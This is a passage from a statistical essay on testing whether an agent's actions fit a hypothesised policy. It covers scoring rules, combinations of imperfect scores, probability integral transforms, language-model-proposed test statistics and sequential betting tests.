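Albrecht and Ramamoorthy chose the skew-normal curve because they believed that the fluctuations of $T$ eventually become normal for any bounded score. Their proof treats the terms of $T$ at different steps as independent, but each term is a running score that includes the actions from earlier steps. For example, the scores after 100 and 101 steps share 100 actions, and their correlation is about 0.995 if the score averages over steps.

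Suppose that the score of a single action has the same variance $\sigma^2$ at every step, and let $H_t = 1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1t$. A running average over $\tau$ steps has variance $\sigma^2/\tau$. If the running averages were independent, the variance of their average would be $\sigma^2 H_t/t^2$. Including the correlations, it is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{t^2}\sum_{\tau=1}^{t}\sum_{\tau'=1}^{t}\frac{1}{\max(\tau,\tau')} = \frac{\sigma^2\,(2t - H_t)}{t^2}.$$

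After 10,000 steps, $H_t$ is 9.8, so the true variance is about 2,000 times the value assumed in the proof. The standardised sum in the proof should have a standard deviation near 1, but the standard deviation is about 45 and keeps growing.

The algorithm itself does not use the faulty variance, because it learns the spread from simulated runs. For scores that average over steps, we can also recover the normal limit by regrouping the terms. If $x_s$ is the score of the action at step $s$, the average of the running scores is

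$$\sum_{s=1}^{t} w_s x_s, \qquad w_s = \frac1t\left(\frac1s + \frac1{s+1} + \dots + \frac1t\right).$$

The simulated actions are independent draws given the real history, so this is a weighted sum of independent terms. Its distribution approaches a normal curve if no single step dominates the sum, which holds as long as the scores of individual steps keep varying by at least some minimum amount.

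The approach is slow because early actions get most of the weight. In the five-row table, the first action has a weight of 0.46 and the last has a weight of 0.04. If every step has the same variance, the first action accounts for 14 per cent of the total variance after 100 steps and still 0.5 per cent after 10,000.

An observer would do better to average the individual step scores once. This reduces the variance from about $2\sigma^2/t$ to $\sigma^2/t$, so the test needs only about half as many steps to detect a steady departure.

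The observed actions need a further argument because they help create the histories that follow, so they are not independent. If the hypothesis is true, each action's score has a deviation from its expected value that still averages zero, whatever happened before. Statisticians call such deviations *martingale differences*, and they have their own central limit theorem, which also requires the total variance to become predictable as the record grows. Nolde and Ziegel (2017), in *Elicitability and backtesting*, use the martingale difference property to test banks' forecasts of their losses, where the data are not independent either.

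None of this helps with $z_3$, which does not average over steps. With two actions and fixed hypothesised probabilities, $z_3$ is 1 minus the absolute error of a frequency. An absolute error cannot fall below zero, and its typical size is comparable to its spread, so its distribution stays skewed however long the record is.

### Simulating along the real history

Each simulated action responds to the real history, which contains the agent's real past actions, not the simulated ones. The observer therefore needs no model of the signals or of the other agents. If a simulated run created its own history, the observer would have to know how everyone else would have responded to it.

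A rank test is convenient, but it keeps its stated level only if the observed and simulated scores are *exchangeable*, meaning that swapping them would not change their joint distribution, as *Nonparametric testing of the covariate significance for spatial point patterns* (2022) explains. The scores are exchangeable if the agent's past actions don't influence its later probabilities, either directly or through the responses of others, but may not be if they do.

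Suppose an agent chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, but switches permanently to the first action once it has taken the second improbably often (a one-sided p-value of 0.05 or less). The observer's hypothesis describes this policy exactly. After the switch, the hypothesis gives the first action probability 1, so every simulated run takes it too, and the earlier surplus of the second action remains as improbable as it was at the switch. If the observer tests the average log score once, after ten steps, at a level of 0.05, the test rejects this true hypothesis 7.7 per cent of the time. Rejection becomes certain if the agent plays long enough. If the simulated agents had their own histories, they would have switched at similar moments, and the test would have rejected the true hypothesis at most 5 per cent of the time.

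Few agents behave this way. For a score that averages over steps, the error fades if the agent's past actions have no lasting effect on how much its later scores vary. The error is most likely to matter when an early action makes the agent permanently more predictable.

### Perfect scores that reject nobody

Since the algorithm never compares the scores of two hypotheses, neither consistency nor perfection gives it power.

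The clearest case is a uniform hypothesis, which gives every action the same probability and therefore the same log, quadratic and spherical score. The observed score equals every simulated score, so the test can never reject the hypothesis. The same is true of $z_1$ and $z_2$. An observer who uses the log score to test the even mix against the cycling rock-paper-scissors player sees −1.10 in every round, which is the score expected under the even mix.

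The imperfect score $z_3$ works better here. The even mix scores 1 after each full cycle, which is suspiciously high for a random player. After 300 rounds, a truly random player has taken each move exactly 100 times with probability 0.0028, so a test that checks for scores that are too high as well as too low would reject the even mix at the 0.01 level.

With two actions and the same hypothesised probabilities at every step, the exact p-value doesn't depend on whether the score is consistent. If the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, the two actions score 1 and 0.43 under $z_1$, 0.88 and 0.72 under $z_2$, −0.36 and −1.20 under the log score, and 0.82 and 0.02 under the quadratic score. The average of each score over a record rises linearly with the number of times the agent took the first action. All four scores therefore rank the possible records in the same order and give the same exact p-value,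 although two of them are perfect and the other two are not consistent. They can disagree only when the hypothesised probabilities change from step to step, because they then weight the steps differently.

### Departures that leave the score unchanged

With three or more actions, a false hypothesis can survive even when the score varies. Suppose the hypothesis gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at every step. A true follower has an expected log score of

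$$0.5\ln 0.5 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.2\ln 0.2 = -1.030.$$

An agent that plays the actions with probabilities 0.419, 0.483 and 0.098 has an expected score of

$$0.419\ln 0.5 + 0.483\ln 0.3 + 0.098\ln 0.2 = -1.030.$$

This agent takes the most likely action less often than the hypothesis predicts, which lowers its score, but it also takes the least likely action less often, which raises its score by the same amount. The effects also cancel for every policy on the line from (0.341, 0.659, 0) to (0.633, 0, 0.367), so an agent can stop taking one of the actions entirely without changing its expected score.

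More data do not help the test detect this agent. Its score also varies slightly less from step to step than a true follower's, with a standard deviation of 0.31 instead of 0.36. In a long record, a two-sided test at level 0.05 rejects the hypothesis about 2 per cent of the time for this agent, compared with 5 per cent for a true follower.

The cancellation has a general form. If $p$ is the hypothesised distribution and $q$ the true one, the agent's expected log score falls short of a true follower's by

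$$D(q \,\|\, p) + h(q) - h(p),$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $h$ is the entropy, a measure of randomness equal to minus the expected log score of the true probabilities. The same combination appears in a bound on missed detections in *Testing for Typicality with Respect to an Ensemble of Learned Distributions* (2020). In the example, the divergence is 0.086 and the agent's entropy is 0.086 lower than the hypothesis's. The test misses the agent because it is wrong for the hypothesis by exactly as much as it is more predictable.

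Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues found this problem in image models in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019). A model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave a higher probability to photographs of house numbers, which it would almost never generate. They built a test that rejects a batch of images if its average log score is too far above or below the expected value. They note that the test can still miss a batch whose typical members are also typical of the model, and that this is more likely when the model's entropy is higher. A uniform policy is the extreme case because it has the highest possible entropy.

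One partial remedy is to test the whole distribution of the scores instead of their average. Knüppel, Krüger and Pohle (2022), in *Score-based calibration testing for multivariate forecast distributions*, compare the two approaches on forecasts of several quantities at once. In one simulation, forecasts had the right means, variances and correlations but understated the chance of extreme outcomes. Over 200 periods, a test of the average log score at level 0.05 rejected these forecasts only 6 or 7 per cent of the time, because their expected score was the same as if they had been correct. A test of whether the scores had the predicted distribution rejected them 47 per cent of the time with two quantities and 94 per cent with four.

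In the three-action example, the corresponding test checks how often each of the three possible log scores occurs. Under the hypothesis, the middle score should occur in 30 per cent of steps, but it occurs in 48 per cent. After 100 steps, a chi-squared test at level 0.01 would reject the hypothesis about nine times in ten. The test would still have no power if the hypothesis were uniform, because all the scores would then be the same.

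Errors at different steps can also cancel. Suppose the hypothesis gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at every step, but the agent uses 0.9 and 0.1 at odd steps and 0.5 and 0.5 at even steps. Over any even number of steps, both the expected average score and the expected frequency of each score match the hypothesis. The observer can detect the difference only by separating the odd steps from the even ones. Something similar happened with the random policies in Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's experiments. The observed frequencies and the averaged hypothesised probabilities both approached the uniform distribution, so the test based on $z_3$ alone had very poor accuracy on false hypotheses.

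### Rejection tests and comparison tests

Banking regulators face the same choice between testing one hypothesis and comparing two. For example, a bank forecasts the loss it should exceed on only one day in a hundred, and the regulator later checks these forecasts against actual losses. Nolde and Ziegel call this a *traditional backtest* if it tests whether the bank's method is correct, and a *comparative backtest* if it tests whether the method predicts better or worse than a standard one. These correspond to a rejection test and a comparison test of a policy.

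Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015) say in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk* that comparing models requires a strictly consistent score, but that whether one exists is "not relevant" to checking a single model. A traditional backtest only needs a statistic whose distribution is known when the model is correct.

Passing a traditional backtest, however, is little evidence of good forecasts. Nolde and Ziegel point out that the test's power can almost never be controlled, because forecasts can be wrong in too many ways. One of their simulations tested, over 5,000 days, a method that made a false assumption about the shape of the losses. Losses exceeded its forecasts on 1.0 per cent of days, as they should, and its p-value was 1.000. The ideal forecasts, which used the process that generated the data, had a p-value of only 0.364. A strictly consistent score ranked the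 ideal forecasts first and the flawed method fifth out of ten, and the comparative backtest found the difference significant.

Fissler and his co-authors add that a traditional backtest checks forecasts only against the information used to make them, so a simple model that leaves out useful information can pass even when a better model is available. The same problem arises with the agent that alternates between 0.9 and 0.5. A hypothesis of 0.7 at every step is right on average if we ignore whether the step is odd or even, but a rival hypothesis that uses this information has an expected log score 0.10 higher per step.

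A comparison test can also detect the agent that plays its actions with probabilities 0.419, 0.483 and 0.098, if the observer includes that policy as a rival. The rival's expected lead over the hypothesis is 0.086 per step, and the total lead reaches twice its standard error after about 90 steps. The rejection test based on the same log score would never detect this agent.

Nolde and Ziegel recommend a comparison with three outcomes, following a proposal by Fissler and his co-authors. The bank's method is in the green zone if it predicts significantly better than the standard one, in the red zone if it predicts significantly worse, and in the yellow zone if the evidence is inconclusive. Requiring a green result puts the burden of proof on the bank. An observer can use the same zones to compare a hypothesised policy with a rival, but a green result shows only that the hypothesis predicts significantly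 better than that rival, and both may be false.

The two kinds of test can coincide. In the five-row table, the uniform policy gives agent 2's actions a probability of 1/243, which is 8.6 times their probability under the hypothesis. Because the uniform policy gives every run the same probability, this ratio is highest for the runs with the lowest log scores. If the hypothesis is true, the exact probability of a log score as low as agent 2's is 0.0057, so the observer can reject the hypothesis at 0.01. Neyman and Pearson proved that rejecting when the ratio of the rival's probability to the hypothesis's is high enough gives the greatest possible power against the chosen rival. Rejecting the hypothesis when the log score is low is therefore the best test against an agent that acts uniformly at random. The test has no power when the hypothesis is uniform, because the hypothesis and the rival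 are then the same policy.

An observer who suspects that the player is following a particular policy can use that policy as the rival. If the player may be cycling, the observer can divide the probability of the moves under the cycling policy by their probability under the even mix, use this ratio as the score, and calculate its distribution under the even mix. A player following the even mix continues the cycle for five rounds after the first with probability 1/243, or about 0.004, so six rounds of cycling are enough to reject the even mix at the 0.01 level. The log score alone could not reject it even after a million rounds. The observer has to choose the rival and the number of rounds before seeing the moves, because a rival written afterwards can fit any record perfectly.

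## Combining several imperfect scores

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy did not expect to find a perfect score, so they proposed using several imperfect ones together. If every score is consistent, the true policy is among the hypotheses that maximise each of them. Adding another score can therefore only shrink the set of hypotheses that maximise all of them. This argument is sound for choosing between hypotheses, but it does not apply to the rejection test they used it for.

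### The intersection argument

Suppose the scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ are all consistent, and let $z = \sum_k w_k z_k$ with every weight $w_k$ positive. If $\pi$ is the true policy and $\pi'$ is any other hypothesis, the true policy's expected lead is

$$\mathbb{E}[z(\mathbf{a}, \pi)] - \mathbb{E}[z(\mathbf{a}, \pi')] = \sum_k w_k \Big( \mathbb{E}[z_k(\mathbf{a}, \pi)] - \mathbb{E}[z_k(\mathbf{a}, \pi')] \Big).$$

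Consistency means that no term in the sum is negative, so the total isn't either, and the weighted sum is consistent. The total is zero only if every term is zero. The hypotheses that maximise the sum are therefore exactly those that maximise every individual score:

$$\Pi^z(\pi) = \bigcap_k \Pi^{z_k}(\pi).$$

If one of the scores singles out the truth, so does the sum. *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (2022) gives the same proof for mixtures of two scoring rules.

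The sum of several imperfect scores can be a perfect score. Suppose there are three actions, and an observer scores only the prediction for action 1, using minus the squared difference between the hypothesised probability of action 1 and the outcome (1 if the agent took it, 0 if not). Every hypothesis with the right probability for action 1 gets the highest expected score. If the observer adds the same score for action 2, only hypotheses with both probabilities right get the highest expected total, and their probability for action 3 must also be right because the three add up to 1. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (Pic, Dombry and colleagues, 2024) describes a standard weather score that adds up Brier scores in this way, one for the event that a quantity exceeds each possible threshold. Each Brier score checks the forecast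 distribution at one point, so the sum checks the whole distribution.

The argument does not apply to the scores $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ that Albrecht and Ramamoorthy combined, because $z_1$ and $z_2$ are not consistent. When the true probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, the average of the three scores over a long record approaches 0.887 for the true policy and 0.933 for the uniform policy.

An observer who compares hypotheses also has little need for the argument, since the averaged log or quadratic score already singles out the true probabilities. Pic and colleagues recommend using several scores for a different reason, to learn what is wrong with a forecast. For example, squared error checks only the mean, while the variogram score checks how quantities vary together but cannot detect a constant bias. Reading these scores separately shows where a forecast fails, which their sum would hide.

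### Why a sum can miss what its members catch

A rejection test checks one fixed hypothesis, and we need to know which other policies the agent could be following without the test detecting the difference. A summed score fails to detect a departure from the hypothesis if the departure's effects on the individual scores add up to zero, even if it changes every score.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy were aware that adding scores together could lose information, and they proposed to compare the scores "individually" instead. At each step, their statistic takes the difference between two runs of actions under each score, then adds up the weighted differences. But

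$$\sum_k w_k \big( z_k(\tilde{\mathbf{a}}, \pi^*) - z_k(\hat{\mathbf{a}}, \pi^*) \big) = \sum_k w_k z_k(\tilde{\mathbf{a}}, \pi^*) - \sum_k w_k z_k(\hat{\mathbf{a}}, \pi^*),$$

so with fixed weights the result is the same as if they had added the scores first. The later article by Albrecht and colleagues keeps the formula and leaves out the claim about losing information.

In the table's example, the hypothesis assigns three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at every step, but the agent takes them with probabilities 0.435, 0.465 and 0.1.

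| Score | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Expected if the hypothesis is true | Expected for this agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.760 | 0.754 |
| $z_2$ | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.868 | 0.874 |
| Average of the two | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.814 | 0.814 |

The agent lowers $z_1$ by 0.006 and raises $z_2$ by the same amount. A test using $z_2$ alone would detect the departure fairly soon, since the gap reaches two standard errors after 64 steps. A test using the average of $z_1$ and $z_2$ would never detect it, because the two changes cancel. Different weights would let the test detect this agent, but any fixed weights produce a single score that misses some other departures.

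Partial cancellation can also greatly increase the number of steps a test needs. Suppose the hypothesis gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the agent uses 0.8 and 0.2. Taking the likelier action more often raises $z_1$ and $z_2$, but it lowers $z_3$ because the frequencies no longer match the hypothesis. A two-sided test of $z_1$ at the 0.01 level has an even chance of rejecting the hypothesis after about 140 steps. A test that rejects when the average of all three scores is too low needs about 4,700 steps. If the agent uses 0.6 and 0.4 instead, all three scores fall together, and the test of the average needs about 110 steps.

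### How many scores it takes

For scores that average over steps, we can count how many an observer needs. Suppose the hypothesis gives $n$ actions the probabilities $p_a$ at every step, all of them positive, and the agent uses a different fixed mix $q_a$. If a score gives action $a$ the value $s_a$, it misses the departure when

$$\sum_a (q_a - p_a)\, s_a = 0.$$

The differences $q_a - p_a$ always add up to zero, so they can vary in $n - 1$ independent directions. The equation removes one of these directions, and the score misses every departure in the remaining hyperplane. With two actions, no departures remain, so any score that gives the two actions different values detects every departure. With three actions, each score misses the departures along one line, and two scores with different lines together detect every departure. In general, an observer needs $n - 1$ independent scores (19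 for twenty actions) and has to track them separately.

The scores must also be independent, meaning that none of them is a constant plus a weighted sum of the others. For a given set of hypothesised probabilities, the quadratic score and $z_1$ fail this condition, because $z_1$ is $p_a$ divided by a constant and the quadratic score is $2p_a$ minus a constant. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, $z_1$ gives the three actions 1, 0.6 and 0.4, and the quadratic score gives them 0.62, 0.22 and 0.02, which is 0.38 less in each case. Both scores therefore miss exactly the same departures, as does the spherical score, which is also proportional to $p_a$. These scores can complement one another only when the hypothesised probabilities change from step to step, because they then weight the steps differently.

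Adding more scores of this kind doesn't always help. The log, quadratic and spherical scores, $z_1$ and $z_2$ all give the same value to actions that are equally likely under the hypothesis. If the hypothesis gives two actions a probability of 0.25 each and the agent takes them with probabilities 0.4 and 0.1, no combination of these five scores will detect the difference. When the hypothesis is uniform, they can't detect any departure from it. The simplest remedy is to count how often the agent takes each action, leaving out one action because its count follows from the others.

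Because $z_3$ pools the actions before comparing them with the hypothesis, the count of $n - 1$ does not apply to it. In a long record of a fixed mix it approaches

$$1 - \tfrac12 \sum_a |q_a - p_a|,$$

which is below 1 for every false mix. If the hypothesis is an even mix of three actions, a true follower has an expected $z_3$ of about 0.97 after 300 steps. An agent that uses 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has an expected $z_3$ of about 0.83, although its log score is exactly what the hypothesis predicts.

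Checking a policy that reacts to the past takes many more scores. In rock-paper-scissors, a player whose move depends on the previous round faces one of nine situations in each round after the first. Each situation has its own mix of three moves, so checking them all takes 18 scores, two for each situation.

### The experiments with random policies

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy also tested combinations of $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ in their simulations of random policies, which ignore the other player. At every step, such a policy draws a number between 0 and 1 for each action and rescales the numbers to add up to 1. The hypothesis was the true policy in half of the processes and a different random policy in the rest.

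Most combinations were correct at nearly 100 per cent of steps, regardless of the number of actions. Adding $z_1$ or $z_2$ fixed the failure of $z_3$, which uses only averages, but the combination of $z_2$ and $z_3$ took much longer to reject false hypotheses when there were more actions. Raising the significance level from 0.01 to 0.05 changed the accuracies by only a few percentage points.

The improvement over $z_3$ is better explained by how easily $z_1$ detects this kind of error than by Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's intersection argument. They say that the extra scores shrink the set of maximising hypotheses, but that cannot be the reason, because their test never compares hypotheses. With two actions, a true follower has an average $z_1$ of 0.886, while an unrelated random policy averages 0.75. The gap reaches two standard errors after about ten steps, even though Albrecht and Ramamoorthy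 chose random policies because they are "usually hard to distinguish".

The combination of $z_2$ and $z_3$ is probably slow because the two scores differ in scale. With 20 actions, the hypothesised probabilities are all small, so $z_2$ barely varies. Its standard deviation is roughly 0.008 for a single step, and an unrelated policy lowers $z_2$ by about 0.007, so $z_2$ alone can reach two standard errors in about six steps. But $z_3$ varies by chance about 35 times as much as $z_2$ over the same number of steps. An equally weighted average favours whichever score varies most, so the noise in $z_3$ hides the gap in $z_2$ for several thousand steps. Dividing each score by its own standard deviation before adding them would reduce this to about a dozen steps.

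Albrecht and Ramamoorthy also tried four rules that use only one score at each step. One rule picked the score with the largest absolute difference between the two runs of actions, and its results closely resembled those for equal weights. Another picked the score with the smallest absolute difference, which sped up the combination of $z_2$ and $z_3$ but did worse elsewhere. Both results fit the explanation in terms of scale, because the largest difference usually comes from the noisy $z_3$ and the smallest from $z_2$. The other two rules used the signed difference and gave much the same results. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy concluded that the choice of weights matters and left the question of how to choose them for future research.

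### Keeping the scores apart

An observer has to combine the scores so that a rise in one cannot offset a fall in another. One way is to divide each score's difference from its expected value by the score's standard deviation and take the largest absolute value. Another is to square these standardised differences and add them up, after allowing for correlations between the scores. If the observer uses $n - 1$ independent scores and the hypothesised mix is fixed, this sum equals Pearson's chi-squared statistic for the action frequencies, whichever scores they are. For the agent in the table, a test using this sum at a significance level of 0.01 would reject the hypothesis more than four times in five after 100 steps, whereas the average of $z_1$ and $z_2$ never detects that agent.

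Which method is better depends on how the agent's actions depart from the policy. The table assumes 19 uncorrelated scores, a significance level of 0.01 and an 80 per cent chance of rejection. It shows the number of steps each method needs, divided by the number needed by a single score designed for that departure.

| Method | Departure affects one score | Departure affects all 19 equally |
|---|---|---|
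| Largest standardised gap | 1.6 | 7.0 |
| Sum of squares | 2.4 | 2.4 |

*Calibrated Order-Randomized Rosenblatt Tests* (Pournaderi, 2026) found the same pattern in simulations of correlated measurements. A sum of squares had the same power against every departure of a given overall size. A test based on the most extreme values did better when the departure was concentrated in a few measurements, but its power fell by more than 0.30 when a departure of the same size was spread out.

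*New Tests of Uniformity on the Compact Classical Groups* (2016) cites a general result that any test of fit has poor power against small departures, except in a finite number of directions. Whatever the method, an observer who adds scores to cover more directions loses power in the directions already covered.

The observer can also calculate a p-value for each score and then merge the p-values. The simplest rule, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of scores. Simes's rule multiplies the k-th smallest p-value by the number of scores divided by k, for every k, and takes the lowest result. Doubling the average p-value is also valid. The Cauchy rule converts each p-value into a number that becomes very large as the p-value approaches zero, averages these numbers and converts the average back into a p-value.

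| Rule | p-values 0.004 and 0.6 | p-values 0.03 and 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 0.008 | 0.060 |
| Simes | 0.008 | 0.040 |
| Doubled average | 0.604 | 0.070 |
| Cauchy | 0.008 | 0.034 |

Bonferroni and doubling the average p-value are valid however the scores depend on one another, which matters because all the scores use the same actions. Doubling the average is a poor choice, though, when only one score detects the departure. Simes's rule is exact for independent p-values. The Cauchy rule is approximate, and *A powerful goodness-of-fit test using the probability integral transform of order statistics* (Covington and Miller, 2025) multiplies the rule's result by 1.15 to compensate.

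These corrections can waste power. Pournaderi found that they almost cancelled the advantage of combining tests, and recovered that advantage by simulating the distribution of the combined result. An observer with simulated actions can do the same by calculating the largest gap, the sum of squares or the smallest p-value for every simulated run, then ranking the observed value among the simulated ones. The ranking already accounts for the number of scores and the correlations between them.

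### Turning actions into uniform numbers

A method called the *probability integral transform* takes a different approach. It converts each action into a number between 0 and 1 that is uniformly distributed if the hypothesised policy is true. The observer lists the actions in some order and lays their hypothesised probabilities end to end, so that they fill the interval from 0 to 1. Each action then has a segment as long as its probability. The observer finds the segment of the action the agent took and picks a random point in it. If the segment for action $a^t$ starts at $L^t$ and $V^t$ is a fresh random number between 0 and 1, the result is

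$$u^t = L^t + V^t\, \pi^*(H^t)[a^t].$$

If the hypothesis is true, the agent's action falls in each segment with a probability equal to the segment's length, and the point within the segment is random, so $u^t$ is uniform. This holds after every possible history, so the numbers are also independent, even if the agent learns, reacts to others or changes its policy over time. *Enhancement of prediction algorithms by betting* (2021) traces this result for continuous quantities to Lévy's 1937 work, which Rosenblatt later separated from its philosophical setting. Covington and Miller credit Brockwell (2007) with a proof that covers discrete outcomes, such as actions.

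Simulating actions along the real history can reject a true hypothesis too often if the agent's past actions affect its later probabilities. The transform also avoids this problem. When the hypothesis is true, the transformed numbers have the same known distribution however past actions affect later probabilities, so any test of them at a fixed record length keeps its stated significance level.

The order in which the observer lists the actions affects what a test can detect. In the five-row table of agent 2's actions, listing the actions as 1, 2, 3 gives these segments:

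| Step | Segment with actions in the order 1, 2, 3 | Segment with the least likely action first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.1 |
| 2 | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.4 to 1 | 0.4 to 1 |
| 5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.2 |

The segments in the middle column are spread over the whole interval, and their midpoints add up to 2.55, close to the 2.5 expected for five uniform numbers. When the least likely action is placed first, most of the segments lie near zero and their midpoints add up to 1.15. The probability that five uniform numbers have a total that low is 0.017. The observer may choose a new order at every step, as long as the choice does not depend on the action the agent takes.

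The random points add noise, so two observers can reach different conclusions from the same record. *New goodness-of-fit diagnostics for conditional discrete response models* (2017) describes how to reduce the noise by repeating the draws and averaging, or remove it by spreading each action evenly over its segment. The observer must then work out a new distribution for the test statistic, because the simple result for independent uniform numbers no longer applies.

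Using the same record to fit and test the policy also invalidates the result. Tesso and Vehtari (2026) explain in *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* that fitting a model to an observation pulls its predictions towards that observation, which biases the transformed values towards one half. Leaving out each observation in turn removes this bias but makes the values depend on one another, so standard tests reject too rarely. A policy that predicts each action only from earlier ones avoids both problems.

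After applying the transform, the observer must still choose a test of uniformity. If an agent departs from a fixed mix, the numbers bunch up in the segments of the actions it takes too often and thin out in the others. Covington and Miller tested how well standard methods detect such bumps and gaps in samples of 200. The Anderson–Darling test detected a bump at the edges of the interval 84 per cent of the time and one in the middle 39 per cent of the time. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected them 19 and 59 per cent of the time, respectively. A likelihood-ratio test given the true distribution detected both essentially every time. Covington and Miller's own method, which combines many p-values, each sensitive to a different part of the interval, did much better than the standard tests on departures of this kind.

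The observer must also check that the numbers are independent. Under the even mix, a rock-paper-scissors player who cycles through the moves produces a number in the lowest third, then one in the middle third, then one in the highest, and so on. A histogram of these numbers looks uniform, but the observer can predict from each one which third the next will fall in.

A forecast can produce numbers that are uniform and independent without being the best available. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) simulated four forecasters over 10,000 periods. One knew the current state of the weather, one ignored it and always forecast the long-run distribution, and two made errors that roughly cancelled out over time. All four produced nearly uniform histograms. The numbers from the forecaster who ignored the weather were also independent, so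 no test of those numbers alone could have revealed the omission. The average log score did reveal it, because that forecaster's penalty was 1.75, compared with 1.41 for the best forecaster.

Gneiting and colleagues also show that a forecaster can have either uniform transformed numbers or correct average frequencies without having the other. Since $z_3$ checks average frequencies, it can catch errors that a histogram of the transformed numbers misses, and vice versa.

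### Letting a language model propose the scores

An observer who suspects a particular departure from the policy can design a score to detect it. For example, to test the even mix against a player who might avoid repeating moves, the observer could count how often consecutive moves differ. Twelve changes in a row have a probability of 0.008 under the even mix, but a player who cycles through the moves always produces them. The difficulty is thinking of the right score before seeing the actions.

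*CriticAL* (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024) gives this task to a language model. The language model receives a description of the data and the code of the statistical model under test, but not the data itself or the statistical model's predictions. It then writes test statistics as short Python programs. The system runs each program on the real data and on data simulated from the statistical model, calculates a p-value and applies a Bonferroni correction.

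To test this method, Li and colleagues created datasets for which they knew whether the statistical model was right, and the language model proposed 24 statistics for each dataset. The system flagged correct models at a rate close to the chosen significance level, and it detected more of the wrong models than a test based on the mean and variance did. The language model chose statistics that suited each statistical model. For instance, when a model assumed a normal distribution but the data had more extreme values, it proposed kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are. On real data, it often compared subgroups, such as radon levels in basements and on first floors, and found discrepancies that overall averages hid. The same approach suits policies, where a discrepancy may appear only after certain histories.

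Testing many statistics requires many simulations. Li and colleagues calculate each p-value as the proportion of simulated datasets with a statistic at least as high as the real one. This proportion can be zero, and it then stays zero after any correction for multiple testing. If an observer counts the observed record as one of the runs, they need at least 479 simulated runs before any of 24 statistics can be significant at 0.05 after a Bonferroni correction. Li and colleagues' proportion also treats only high values as evidence, so a suspiciously low number from a program goes undetected.

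*Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses this kind of criticism to develop theories of human behaviour. One AI agent proposes eight statistics on which the best current model of people's choices might differ from the data. Another agent sees the statistics that differ significantly, at the 0.05 level, and writes new models in response. The system was tested on people's judgements of which coin-flip sequences look random, their interpretations of ambiguous descriptions, and their guesses about which numbers belong to a set. In all three areas, it found models that predicted people's responses better than leading models from the literature.

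If the eight statistics were independent and each had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, a true model would be criticised at least once in 34 per cent of rounds. That does little harm in this system, because a criticism only prompts new models, and the system discards any model that predicts clearly worse than the best one. But an observer who wants to reject a policy outright must correct for the number of statistics. The proposer of the statistics must also not have seen the actions under test. If it needs examples, the observer can show it one part of the record and run the test on the rest.

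## Testing while the actions are still arriving

The tests described so far keep their significance level only if the observer fixes the length of the record in advance and tests once. Someone who plays against an agent, or polices it, usually wants to know as soon as possible if it departs from the policy, so they test again after every action. Each test is another chance to reject a true hypothesis, as with Conitzer and Sandholm's repeated epochs. A hundred independent tests at level 0.01 would have a 63 per cent chance of rejecting a true hypothesis at least once.

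Repeated tests of a growing record are not independent, because each test includes all the earlier actions. The chance of a false rejection still grows with each test, but more slowly than it would if the tests were independent. If the average score is roughly normal, a two-sided test at level 0.01 after every action rejects a true hypothesis about 11 per cent of the time within 100 actions and about 23 per cent of the time within 10,000. If the observer never stops testing, a false rejection is certain. Ramdas and Wang (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, describe the same problem in laboratories, where a scientist recalculates a p-value after every few subjects and stops once it falls below 0.05, a practice statisticians call "sampling to a foregone conclusion".

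An option to collect more data can invalidate a p-value even if nobody uses it. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) gives the example of a manager who hears that a trial of 50 patients looks promising and offers to pay for 30 more, then withdraws the offer on learning that the p-value is 0.1. The offer added no patients, but the p-value is valid only if the trial would have ended at 50 whatever the result.

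Albrecht and Ramamoorthy measured accuracy in steps, so 99 per cent accuracy for true hypotheses could mean that the test rejected the hypothesis at every step of one run in a hundred, or that it raised a false alarm lasting 100 of the 10,000 steps in every run. They suggest that an agent should replace a hypothesis, or fall back on a safe strategy, if the test persistently rejects the hypothesis. But a false rejection can also persist, because successive scores are computed from almost the same actions.

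### Betting against the hypothesis

A different kind of test allows the observer to look after every action, forever, at a fixed level. It works like a series of bets:

1. Before each action, the observer writes down a rival set of probabilities for it. These can depend on everything that has happened so far, including the agent's earlier actions.
2. The agent acts. The observer divides the rival's probability for that action by the hypothesised probability.
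3. The observer multiplies together all the ratios so far.
4. If the product reaches $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the significance level, the observer rejects the hypothesis. Otherwise the observer can continue or stop at any time.

The product is the money a gambler would have after starting with one dollar and staking everything on each action, at odds that are fair if the hypothesis is true. With $r$ for the rival policy, it is

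$$W_t = \prod_{\tau=1}^{t} \frac{r(H^\tau)[a^\tau]}{\pi^*(H^\tau)[a^\tau]}.$$

In the five-row table of agent 2's actions, a rival that gives each action a probability of one third produces these bets:

| Step | Hypothesised probability of the action taken | Ratio | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.67 | 5.56 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.67 | 9.26 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.56 | 5.14 |
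| 5 | 0.2 | 1.67 | 8.57 |

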